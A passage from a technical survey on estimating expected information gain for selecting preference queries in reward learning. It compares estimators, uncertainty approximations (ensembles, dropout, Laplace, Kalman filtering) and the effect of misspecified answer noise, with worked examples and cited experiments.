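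The results from Dinkel's team show where each view holds. With a million samples, the best ventilator setting scores 7.339 nats with reuse and 7.356 with leave-one-out. The runner-up is about 0.2 nats behind on either estimate, so the bias is too small to matter. The metal problem had only 1,000 samples because each simulation is slow. Its best experiment scores 6.66 nats with reuse and 26.2 with their leave-one-out method. Both estimates rank the same experiment first, but they differ on second place, and the experiment ranked fifth with reuse is third with leave-one-out. The reported accuracy for this problem is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference answer and the 1,000 test runs all draw on the same 1,000 stored simulations.

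The number of samples needed depends on how much information an answer carries. An EIG of 8.5 nats means, roughly, that a typical answer narrows the possibilities by a factor of 5,000, so a sample of 1,000 reward models may contain none close to the one that produced the answer, other than that model itself. A rating from one to five carries at most 1.61 nats, and a few hundred reward models usually suffice. A full ranking of ten responses can carry up to 15.1 nats, and for long rankings the bias may easily exceed the difference between the best two queries.

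### Laplace approximations and multilevel sampling

Several methods reduce the computation needed for the inner average. The Laplace method approximates the posterior after each simulated answer with a Gaussian. This removes the inner sampling, but Beck and colleagues point out that it adds a bias unless the posterior is Gaussian. More samples don't remove this bias.

One proposal is to use the Gaussian only as a guide to where to sample. The program draws its inner samples near the Gaussian's peak, where the simulated answer is likely, and reweights them to correct for sampling there. This method, called importance sampling, adds no bias of its own and needs orders of magnitude fewer inner samples. It also reduces the risk of underflow, which makes the score infinite when every probability in the inner average is too small for the computer to represent. Working with logarithms throughout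 also avoids underflow, though it doesn't help if the samples are in the wrong place.

Both methods can go wrong when an answer fits two quite different kinds of reward. If the two peaks are equally large and the Gaussian covers only one, the score for that answer is typically ln 2, or 0.693 nats, too high, because the calculation ignores the remaining uncertainty about which kind of reward is right. The error therefore favours questions that leave the learner with two rival explanations. The Laplace method is also difficult to use with neural-network reward models, because it needs second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and these are hard to compute when there are many parameters.

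Multilevel Monte Carlo starts with a rough estimate from a small inner sample and adds a series of corrections. Each correction is the difference between the estimates from a smaller and a larger inner sample for the same simulated answer. Later corrections take more computation but are usually small, so the program needs to compute them for few simulated answers. *Median Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo for Nested Integration* (Bartuska, Liu and Tempone, 2026) compares how much more work each method needs to make the error ten times smaller. Ordinary nested Monte Carlo takes 1,000 times as much work, and multilevel sampling takes 100 times as much. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random draws with evenly spread points, and its best multilevel version takes about eight times as much work for the same reduction in error.

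These savings matter less for ranking queries than the figures suggest. Some multilevel versions remove the bias entirely, but their scores are still noisy, so selecting the highest score still favours queries whose scores happen to be too high. Quasi-Monte Carlo also requires a way to turn chosen points into reward models, which an ensemble of separately trained networks doesn't provide.

### Upper and lower bounds

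Variational methods replace the difficult part of the calculation with a distribution q that the program fits to simulated data. If q approximates the distribution of answers, the result is an upper bound. If it approximates the posterior after each answer, the result is a lower bound:

upper bound = EIG + KL( P(y) ‖ q(y) )

lower bound = EIG − average KL( P(r | y) ‖ q(r | y) )

The error in each bound is the distance between q and the distribution that q replaces. This distance varies between queries, so a ranking by the bound partly reflects how well q fits each query.

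Suppose a person rates responses on a slider, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of one point. On query C, half the reward models predict a rating three points above the middle and half predict three points below. On query D, the predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points. Query D is the better question, with an EIG of 0.80 nats against 0.69 for C. If q is the best-fitting normal distribution, the upper bound for D is correct because q fits D's ratings exactly. But q fits C's two clusters badly, which raises C's upper bound to 1.15 nats, so the program asks C. A more flexible q, such as a mixture of two normal distributions, would restore the right order. With a lower bound, the program makes the opposite mistake and neglects queries whose answers would leave a posterior that q can't match.

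Contrastive bounds, which include the reuse estimate, need no fitted distribution but have a ceiling. The inner average includes the model that produced the answer, so it is at least 1/N of the answer's probability under that model. The ratio of that probability to the average is therefore at most N, and the score is at most ln N. With 100 reward models the ceiling is 4.61 nats. This doesn't matter for yes-or-no comparisons or five-point ratings, which can't provide that much information. But two rankings with true information gains of 6 and 9 nats would both score just under 4.61 at best, and which one scored higher could be due to chance. In the metal problem the ceiling was 6.91 nats, and the three highest reuse scores were between 6.34 and 6.66.

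A better estimator can't fully solve this problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered any method that uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information that holds with 99% confidence whatever the underlying distribution. They proved that, for N of at least 50, the bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. That limit is 18.8 nats for 1,000 samples, and certifying 30 nats would take about 270,000 samples. The limit arises because N samples have at least a one-in-four chance of missing an event with probability 1/N, and such an event can greatly change the true mutual information.

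The theorem limits only guarantees that make no assumptions about the distribution. A preference learner does make assumptions, because its answer model gives a formula for the probability of each answer, and McAllester and Stratos leave open the possibility that bounds for particular distributions could do better. They also suggest estimating the two entropies in the EIG separately, each with its own fitted model, and subtracting. The resulting estimate can track large values, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Poor predictions from the model that isn't given the reward push the score too high, while poor predictions from the model that is given it push the score too low.

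### Questions in natural language

A language model can write questions, imagine possible users and estimate how each would reply. With open-ended replies, the reuse score quickly approaches its maximum. Suppose the program has 100 imagined users with written profiles and simulates a 40-word reply from one of them. If each word is on average 1.3 times as likely under that user's profile as under any other, the whole reply is about 36,000 times as likely. The reuse score is then 4.60 nats, just below the maximum of 4.61. Any question with replies of this length would score about the same, even if the users' replies differed only in style.

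*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking only multiple-choice questions. The language model proposes candidate questions and hypotheses about the user. For each question and hypothesis, it gives a probability for every possible answer, and the program sums over the answers as in the plug-in estimate.

Earlier methods of this kind generally assumed that a hypothesis determines the answer. This reduces the EIG to the entropy of the predicted answer and makes the methods favor noisy questions again. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of guessing a famous person. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits but an EIG of only 0.01, while asking whether the person is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits and an EIG of 0.80. Calculating the full EIG requires no extra calls to the language model.

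The team tested this on 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each category and a second copy of the language model giving the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target when they changed one part of the method at a time:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Entropy in place of EIG | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| EIG from uncertainty about the hypothesis | 70% | 55% | 26% |
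| Language model picks the best question itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Unfiltered hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The standard errors are between 2.6 and 5 percentage points, so the advantage over entropy is clear for celebrities and less certain for animals. The full method also came first in every category with the five other language models tested.

The third row shows an error that ordinary probability models don't have. The answer-based and reward-based forms of the EIG agree only if both use the same joint distribution, and a language model doesn't guarantee this. Asking it for a hypothesis and then an answer implies a different joint distribution from asking in the reverse order, so the two calculations can rank the same questions differently. Choudhury and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty over either the hypothesis or the answer, whichever is simpler, which is usually the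 answer. They also recommend calculating the overall probability of each answer by averaging over the hypotheses. If the language model is asked for that probability directly, the score is no longer a true mutual information and can be negative.

The last row shows how much the results depend on the hypotheses. Without further constraints, the language model often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and it put too much probability on a few hypotheses. The full method asks for varied hypotheses, discards those that conflict with the answers so far, and weights the rest equally.

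Scoring every candidate at every turn is slow. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) discusses amortising this work, which generally means doing the slow computation once, during training. If the training uses a biased score, the bias will carry over to every question chosen with the trained model.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried a task closer to preference learning. The program asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten. The full method's recommendations earned higher ratings than those of a language model that chose its own questions. Selecting questions by entropy did no better than that baseline. The full method's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of language model, which is encouraging because a real person won't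 answer exactly as the questioner predicts. However, language models played all the users and rated the films, so the experiment doesn't establish how well these scores work for choosing questions for people.

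## Approximating the uncertainty about the reward

Drawing more reward models reduces the errors described so far, but it can't correct a wrong posterior. Zhou and Biyik found some evidence of this when they trained reward models for simulated robots. They measured the average log-likelihood of held-out answers, which is zero for perfect predictions and more negative for worse ones. Increasing an ensemble from 5 networks to 100 improved the average from −0.52 to −0.31. Increasing the number of dropout samples from 5 to 100 changed it only from −0.77 to −0.72, which is less than the variation between runs.

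For a comparison, the posterior affects the score only through the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). If the reward models disagree mildly and β is 1, then

EIG ≈ ½ × σ′(m) × v

Here m is the average gap, v is the variance of the gap across the posterior, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at a tie, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0177 at a gap of 4. Each of the common approximations gets v wrong by more for some queries than for others, which can change the ranking of the queries.

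### Several heads on one frozen language model

A language model converts a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, and a small component called a head converts the embedding into a reward. The ensemble that needs the fewest computing resources freezes the language model, known as the backbone, and trains several heads from different random starting weights. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten linear heads on one copy of Google's Gemma-2B. The heads have 20,480 weights in total, and the whole ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes, while ten separate models would take up about 90. Melikidze and colleagues use small neural networks as heads.

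In a linear head, plain gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that past comparisons involved. Each head keeps its random starting weights in the other directions, so the heads disagree about traits that no comparison has covered. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, encourages this disagreement by penalising movement away from each head's starting weights.

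But the heads' predictions can differ only over information the embedding contains. If the heads' weights vary equally in every direction, v is proportional to the squared distance between the two embeddings. Suppose a change of tone moves the embedding by 1 unit, while replacing a real citation with an invented one moves it by 0.1. The citation question then has one-hundredth of the variance and about one-hundredth of the score, and adding heads doesn't help. Even if the program asks about citations, the two embeddings are so close that the heads can't easily learn from the answer.

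### Ensembles that start from one pretrained model

Fine-tuning the whole network lets the embedding change as well. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a randomly initialized final layer and trained all of its weights on comparisons. To make the copies differ more, they dropped a random subset of about half the comparisons for each copy and counted the rest double.

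This resampling produces disagreement about traits that have come up once or twice. If a trait appeared in one past comparison, each copy has a 50% chance of leaving that comparison out. The chance of leaving out every relevant comparison falls to 12.5% with three and 0.1% with ten. If no past comparison involved the trait, resampling creates no disagreement about it, because there is nothing to leave out. Resampling alone would therefore rank a question about a barely tested trait above one about an untested trait. The disagreement about untested traits has to come from the random final layers.

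The copies also share whatever the language model learned in pretraining. If it associates a confident tone with correctness, all the copies may start with that association, and a question that would test it scores close to zero. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles were more diverse and consistently gave better results. This is only indirect evidence about choosing questions, because the comparison tested how well ensembles resist exploitation when engineers train a language model against them. Gleave and Irving had earlier reported negative results with reward ensembles and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause.

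Low-rank adapters (LoRA) take less memory because they leave the pretrained weights frozen and add small trainable matrices to the layers. An ensemble of adapters can recover a trait that the original embedding discards, but its members still share the same pretraining. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters. Even eight independent draws from the true posterior would have a 66% chance of missing a minority group of reward models that holds 5% of the posterior probability.

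### Dropout

Dropout gets all its reward models from one trained network, so the variation between them depends on how that network uses its features and does not necessarily shrink as answers accumulate.

Suppose a reward model has one linear layer, and politeness alone accounts for a reward gap of 2 between two responses. With a dropout rate of 0.3, as in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, 30% of the sampled models ignore politeness, and the rest scale its effect up to 2.86 to keep the average at 2. The query's estimated information gain is 0.128 nats, whether the gap of 2 was learned from five past comparisons or five thousand. If nobody has asked about a feature and its weight is still near zero, dropping it changes almost nothing, so a query about it scores near zero. Dropout then favours a query about a feature the model has already learned well over one about a feature it hasn't learned.

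The effect is weaker when a network spreads a preference over many features. If 100 features each contribute 0.02 to the gap, the politeness query scores less than 0.001 nats. But the score is just as low after only five comparisons, when asking about politeness may still be worthwhile.

Older evidence of this problem comes from image classification. Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, used dropout to choose which images of handwritten digits to label, and the chosen images showed some digits far more often than others, especially early on. To find out whether those digits were harder to classify, they trained the same network on all 60,000 images, and it wasn't particularly uncertain about them. The dropout network was also overconfident about images unlike any it had trained on. Combining three dropout networks with different starting weights reduced the overconfidence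 and improved accuracy.

### A Gaussian around the best-fitting head

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained head, since it centres a Gaussian on the best-fitting weights. For a linear head, the inverse of the Gaussian's covariance matrix is

H = λI + Σ σ′(gapₛ) zₛzₛᵀ

where zₛ is the difference between the two embeddings in past comparison s, and λ is the precision of the prior (precision is one divided by variance). A new query with embedding difference z has gap variance v = zᵀH⁻¹z. Every past comparison adds precision in the direction of its own difference, and a direction that no comparison has touched keeps its prior variance of 1/λ.

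*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies this method to a head with about 512 weights on a frozen language model. The matrix has 262,144 entries, while for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion. Like an ensemble of heads, the method misses any trait that the frozen embedding discards. Because its approximation has a single peak, it also undervalues questions that would separate two quite different accounts of what the person wants. Liu and colleagues observe that query selection based on classical experimental design often relies on such local approximations.

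### Dropping the weights on past comparisons

The factor σ′(gapₛ) in H gives less weight to comparisons with a predictable answer. The person chooses the better response 98% of the time when the gap is 4 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so the answers hardly distinguish the two gaps. A past comparison with a gap of 4 has a weight of 0.0177, about one-fourteenth of the 0.25 for a tie.

These weights depend on the current reward model, so the program has to recalculate the whole sum after every update. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weights in its mathematical analysis but drops them in the practical version of the method to save computation, adding just zₛzₛᵀ to the matrix for each comparison. *RewardUQ* does the same.

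If every past comparison had the same gap, dropping the weights would mostly rescale the variances. With unequal gaps, it can reverse the order of two queries. Suppose a person has compared 20 pairs of responses that differed only in accuracy, each with a gap of 4, and 10 pairs that differed only in length, each close to a tie. Each comparison involves a difference of one unit in its trait, and λ is 0.1. The next query could be about accuracy or length. The accuracy query offsets the difference in accuracy with another trait whose value is already known, so the two responses look equally good. The length query is also close to a tie.

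| | Accuracy query | Length query |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with weights | 0.1 + 20 × 0.0177 = 0.45 | 0.1 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.6 |
| Variance of the gap | 2.21 | 0.385 |
| EIG (nats) | 0.164 | 0.042 |
| Precision without weights | 0.1 + 20 = 20.1 | 0.1 + 10 = 10.1 |
| Variance of the gap | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| EIG (nats) | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The accuracy query provides about four times as much information, but it scores half as much without the weights. The past answers showed that the person prefers accurate responses, but not how much of something else they would give up for accuracy. A learner without the weights treats such trade-offs as settled, so it neglects them.

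Das and colleagues point out that their theoretical guarantee still holds after the change. The guarantee depends on κ, the largest possible value of 1/σ′, and the true standard deviation of a gap is at most √κ times the one calculated without weights. If gaps go up to 4, κ is 57 and the calculated standard deviation can be too small by a factor of 7.5. Even with an error of this size, the guarantee shows that learning will eventually succeed, but it doesn't ensure that the order of the queries stays the same.

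Both versions may well have behaved similarly in their experiments. For the dialogue task, they built a training set of 8,000 comparisons. According to another reward model, 4,500 of these had a gap of less than 1, and only 1,000 had a gap above 3. When the gap is less than 1, the weights are all between 0.197 and 0.25.

Keeping the weights takes little computation for a small head. For a head with 512 weights and 10,000 past comparisons, rebuilding the matrix takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in roughly a second. A program with a larger head could rebuild the matrix once every few rounds.

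Ranking queries by the variance of the gap alone causes a separate error, because it leaves out the new query's own slope. Suppose one query has an average gap of 4 and a variance of 1, and another has an average gap of 0 and a variance of 0.2. Ranking by variance selects the first, but its EIG is 0.013 nats, against 0.023 for the second. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) criticises two standard design criteria on similar grounds. Both depend on the width of the confidence interval for a gap and ignore its position, so they can select a pair whose whole interval lies above zero, where the preferred response is already clear. Zhao and Jun keep the weights and divide the width by the size of the gap. They aim to predict the winner of every pair rather than to learn the reward itself, but both aims give low priority to comparisons with an obvious winner.

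### Filtering in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a Gaussian over the weights in all layers of a reward network, usually more than 4,000 of them, but lets the weights vary in only 200 directions. To find these directions, the program first trains the network on 8 comparisons, saves 200 snapshots of the weights during training, and extracts the main directions in which the snapshots differ. After each new answer, it updates the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. It can then draw any number of reward models from the Gaussian.

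If learning a trait requires a change of weights outside these 200 directions, a query about that trait has no variance and scores zero. The directions are most likely to miss traits that didn't vary in the 8 initial comparisons. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which should distort the ranking less because they shrink all the scores by a similar factor. With 5,000 weights, 200 random directions capture about 4% of the variance in any particular direction, give or take 0.4 percentage points. On the one task where Zhou and Biyik compared the two methods, snapshot directions worked better in small subspaces, but random directions matched or beat them in larger ones.

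The filter also weights past comparisons differently from the Laplace approximation. Because it treats each answer as a measurement with a fixed amount of noise, a comparison's weight is proportional to the square of σ′. A past comparison with a gap of 4 then gets 1/200 of the weight of a tie, when the correct fraction is 1/14. In the example above, if a tie keeps its correct weight, the variance of the accuracy query is 8.0 instead of 2.21. The filter therefore tends to overvalue the trade-offs that a learner without weights neglects. Zhou and Biyik found that the filter's performance was sensitive to all the noise settings.

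### Uncertainty about a response and uncertainty about a comparison

Instead of working with the reward gap, some programs compute an uncertainty for each response and combine the two afterwards, which ignores the covariance in

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is often large because comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so one head may give every response 3 points more than another head.

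Suppose the heads' overall levels have a variance of 4, and each response adds an independent variance of 0.09. Each reward then has a variance of 4.09, and the covariance between the two rewards is 4. The variance of their gap is 0.18, which gives an EIG of 0.021 nats for a pair that is likely to tie. Ignoring the covariance would raise the variance of the gap to 8.18 and the estimated EIG to 0.32 nats, about 15 times too high. Two identical responses would score nearly as high, although comparing them can't provide any information.

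If the same offsets apply to every response, they add the same 8 to every query's variance. With a limited number of heads, the offsets also correlate by chance with the reward differences that matter, which can distort the ranking. With 20 heads, a query whose true gap variance is 0.18 would rank above one with 0.50 about a third of the time. If the program subtracts the two rewards within each head before calculating the variance, that happens less than 2% of the time.

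Offsets that vary between prompts cause a more systematic error. Two answers to the same prompt share part of their embedding, and this part cancels when they are compared. In a Laplace approximation with λ = 0.1, a shared part with a squared length of 0.5 adds 5 to the variance of each response. Past comparisons that never varied this part do not reduce the added variance, however many there are. Calculating the uncertainty separately for each response therefore favours unusual prompts, even when the two answers are almost the same.

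The confidence bounds in *RewardUQ* give a wider range for the reward gap than ignoring the covariance would. They calculate the highest plausible gap by subtracting the lower bound for one response from the upper bound for the other, which adds the two standard deviations. This is correct only if the rewards have a correlation of −1, but offsets push the correlation towards +1. Melikidze and colleagues also calculate bounds for each response separately. To limit the problem, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls the average of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. This controls offsets on the training prompts, but the heads may still have different offsets on new ones.

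Offsets don't explain all of the disagreement in practice. Banerjee and colleagues found that the variance of their ten heads' rewards for a response ranged from about 3 to 14 across four benchmark categories. The variance of the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses was also substantial, whereas it would have been zero if the heads had differed only by an offset.

Das and colleagues avoid the error by calculating uncertainty from the difference between the two embeddings. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which matches users with language models, explicitly includes the covariance in its formula for the probability of a preference. The plug-in estimate accounts for the covariance automatically, because it converts each sampled reward model's gap into a probability before averaging. The same calculation works for comparisons between answers to different prompts,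 which *Reviving The Classics* (2025) allows. In those comparisons, a prompt's offset doesn't cancel, so the result carries information about it.

### Comparing the approximations on language models

*RewardUQ* compares four of these approximations: 20 small neural-network heads, 8 adapters, dropout with 20 samples, and a Laplace approximation for a linear head. The dropout version trains a language model directly on preferences and derives a reward from how far its probabilities have moved. The backbones were generic Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models trained further on about 26 million comparisons. The team tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computation. They trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons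 each and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners.

A prediction counts as confident if the confidence intervals for the two rewards don't overlap. The main score rises with confident predictions that are right and falls with confident predictions that are wrong. For example, if a method gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident about 2 of its 20 mistakes, its score with the paper's usual setting is 40/(80 + 0.2 × 20) − 2/(20 + 0.2 × 80) = 0.42.

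The Laplace head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. Starting from a model that already had preference training made a large difference, especially for the two methods that freeze the backbone. With a generic Qwen 3 model, those two methods did worse than adapters and dropout, as one would expect if a generic embedding discards some of the traits people care about. Improvements diminished as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

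These results are useful for choosing a backbone, but they don't establish which method selects the best queries, because the study didn't select any. Doubling every uncertainty estimate would change the main score but not a ranking by uncertainty. The intervals also include the offsets, so a method could score worse because of uncertainty that doesn't affect comparisons. The Laplace head leaves out the weights on past comparisons, so the study can't show how well the full version would perform.

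*RewardUQ* also measures calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration was similar for all four methods in the two models the paper examines most closely. But it concerns the average prediction, whereas information gain depends on the spread of predictions around that average. A query on which every reward model predicts 0.5 has the same average as one on which half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, but only the second is worth asking.

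### Comparing the approximations while choosing questions

Zhou and Biyik let each approximation select its own queries. They compared PreferenceEKF with four alternatives: an ensemble of 5 networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and last-layer sampling, which trains the network normally and then uses a Markov chain to sample only the final layer's weights. All five methods used the plug-in EIG. They were tested on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes, each with a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program with access to the true reward answered the queries, and 5–15% of its answers were wrong.

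For every method, they also ran a version that asked random questions. The table shows how much selection raised the average log-likelihood over the course of learning, after normalisation, with one-sided p-values:

| Method | Gain from selecting queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace, whole network | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
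| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF had the best results overall, although its lead over last-layer sampling was only 0.01 and could be due to chance. It was also much faster, at about 12 minutes per run compared with 780. The table suggests that most of its advantage over the ensemble comes from learning more from whatever answers it gets, rather than from asking better questions. It was 0.05 ahead when both methods selected their questions. Working back from the gains in the table, it was about 0.16 ahead when both asked random questions, and with random questions it still did about 0.04 better than the ensemble did with selected ones.

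PreferenceEKF often predicted well right after the initial 8 comparisons, so its gain from selection may be small because good questions had less left to improve. Or its posterior may be good for prediction but poor at identifying informative queries. The ensemble's large gain doesn't prove that it chose the best questions, since it had more room to improve. To separate these explanations, one could let each method choose a set of questions and then train the same reward model on each set.

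When Zhou and Biyik limited every method to 5 reward models, PreferenceEKF still had the highest log-likelihood, so its larger sample of reward models doesn't explain its lead. In a calibration test on one walking task, it had the lowest calibration error and came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

When real people answered, selecting questions worked no better than asking random ones for any of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd-sourced answers reflect several different sets of preferences, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. That can't be the whole explanation, because an ensemble can represent several peaks and it didn't benefit from selection either. The assumed model of how people answer may also have been wrong, in which case even an exact posterior would have produced the wrong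 scores.

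## Separating human noise from ignorance of the reward

The EIG separates a person's own noise from the learner's ignorance of the reward by subtracting the entropy that would remain in the answer if the reward were known. That term comes entirely from the assumed model of how people answer. Some learners leave it out or use a simpler score, and others compute it with a β that nobody has measured.

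### What the simpler scores favour

For mild disagreement, the previous section's formula can be written as

EIG ≈ μ(1 − μ)s² / 2

where μ is the probability of answer A at the average reward gap and s² is the variance of the scaled reward gap, β[r(A) − r(B)], across the posterior. A good query therefore has both an open outcome and reward models that disagree about the gap. Three common substitutes weigh these two factors differently. In each row below, half the reward models give a gap one standard deviation above the mean and half give a gap one standard deviation below it.

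| Query | Mean gap | Variance of gap (s²) | Entropy of predicted answer | Variance of choice probability | EIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Close call | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.0150 | 0.030 |
| Moderate favourite | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.507 | 0.0111 | 0.035 |
| Foregone conclusion | 4 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

The last column is exact. The formula comes within 4% of it, giving 0.031 for the close call and 0.004 for the foregone conclusion. None of the substitutes selects the best query, which is the moderate favourite.

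Predictive entropy depends only on the average probability of each answer, so it favours ties and can't distinguish the close call from two identical clips. Houlsby and colleagues trace this rule to maximum entropy sampling, a method for regression problems in which every measurement has the same noise. There, the second term would subtract the same amount from every score, so dropping it doesn't change their order. But in comparisons, the person's own unpredictability varies, from 0.693 nats at a tie to 0.365 at a gap of 2 and 0.090 at a gap of 4.

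Ranking by the variance of the gap has the opposite fault, as the previous section showed. It puts the comparison with the foregone conclusion first, even though the person will pick the favourite at least 96% of the time whichever reward model is right.

The variance of the choice probability, which Asghari and colleagues use, is roughly [μ(1 − μ)]²s². It includes μ(1 − μ) twice, so it scores lopsided queries too low. Here it selects the close call even though the moderate favourite carries 16% more information. The penalty grows quickly as the answer becomes more predictable, and a query with a 98% predicted answer needs about 13 times the information of a close call to get the same score. A learner that is 98% sure a person rejects invented citations will therefore rarely check whether they do. The EIG needs only a few more logarithms from the same sampled probabilities, so saving computation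 is a weak reason to use the variance instead.

Even the full EIG subtracts only an estimate of the noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that this estimate, the second term, has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate of the unpredictability that would remain after unlimited data. Any error in it causes an equally large error in the EIG as a forecast of how much more predictable the answer can become. Suppose half the reward models give one joke a 0.9 probability of beating another and half give it 0.1, but the person has no preference. The second term is 0.325 nats, while the real noise is 0.693. The EIG of 0.368 therefore predicts an improvement that more answers can't bring, though they could still reveal that the person is indifferent.

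### Volume removal and identical trajectories

Volume removal looks like a different kind of score, but it ranks comparisons exactly as predictive entropy does. It leaves out the rescaling step in Bayes' rule and counts how much of the total probability disappears after an answer. On average, this is

volume removed = 1 − Σ p̄ₐ²

where p̄ₐ is the average probability of answer a. For a comparison the formula becomes 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is largest at p̄ = 0.5, just as entropy is.

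*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that identical trajectories maximize the volume removed, for a choice among any number of options. With K options, the probabilities sum to one, so their squares sum to at least 1/K and the volume removed is at most 1 − 1/K. If all the options are identical, the person picks each with probability 1/K, and the volume removed reaches this maximum. With two identical clips, either answer halves the probability of every reward model, which removes half the volume.

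Bıyık and colleagues contrast a query showing two identical clips with one on which half the reward models are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other. Both queries remove half the volume, but the expected information gain is zero for the identical clips and 0.693 nats for the other query. The plug-in estimate also scores identical clips at zero, however few models it samples, because every model gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

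Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explained in 2019 that the search for the best query tends to stop at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the global one. Adding an "About Equal" answer also prevents identical clips from being optimal, but only by a small margin. With the setting in their experiments, a person shown identical clips says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. The volume removed is then 0.642, or 96% of the maximum of 0.667 for three answers. In their simulations, learning was still faster with the EIG than with volume removal when both methods offered this option.

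In the user study described earlier, each participant answered 15 questions from the EIG and 15 from volume removal, in random order. Participants found the EIG's questions easier (p < 0.005). In the driving and object-tossing simulations, they also found fewer of its pairs indistinguishable and preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from its questions (p < 0.05 or better). This is good evidence that the EIG's questions are better than volume removal's, but the study didn't include random questions, so it doesn't establish an advantage over them. In simulation, the EIG's questions received only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones.

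The later paper also withdraws the 2019 guarantee for always asking the highest-scoring question, because information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular. A fixed list of questions has diminishing returns on average, but a particular answer can make the next question more informative, as when a surprising answer turns a 95–5 posterior into an even split. Volume removal has a guarantee, but it concerns the volume before rescaling, which is a poor measure of learning.

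### When β is wrong

Choosing questions by EIG avoids those a person can't answer, but only if the learner's β is about right. Suppose the learner assumes β = 3 but the person's real β is 0.5. In the first two pairs below, two equally likely reward models disagree about which option is better, by a gap of 1 in the first pair and 4 in the second. In the third pair the gap is again 4, but one model has 85% of the posterior probability.

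| Pair | Score with β = 3 | True EIG with β = 0.5 | Score if β may be 0.5 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ±1, even split | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gap ±4, even split | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Gap ±4, 85–15 split | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The score for the close call is 17 times too high, while the other two are 2 to 2.5 times too high. If the pool contains only the first and third pairs, the learner asks about the first and gets about one-sixth of the information the third would have given. Underestimating β causes the opposite error. A learner that assumes β is 0.5 when it is really 3 skips the close call, although this person would answer it correctly 95% of the time.

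The same β also determines how far the answer moves the posterior. After the ±1 question, the learner puts 95% probability on the reward model that agrees with the answer, when it should put 62%. Since 38% of this person's answers favour the wrong model, the learner will often become confident in the wrong reward. Correcting β only in the selection step would not fix this error.

How often this happens depends on what fixes the scale of the rewards. Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the reward, so a neural reward model trained with β = 1 can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling its rewards. With enough data, a constant error in β largely disappears. It persists if something else limits the rewards, as in the experiments of Bıyık and colleagues, where the vector of reward weights can't be longer than 1. It also persists if β differs between people. A single β fitted to a careful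 person and a careless one overrates close calls for the careless person and underrates them for the careful one.

### Learning the noise along with the reward

One remedy is to treat β as unknown. Houlsby and colleagues call such quantities nuisance parameters and average over them inside both terms of the EIG:

EIG about the reward = H[answer] − average over rewards of H[answer, given the reward but not β]

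The last column of the table uses this formula with β equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. The scores are still too high, but the third pair now ranks above the first, as it should.

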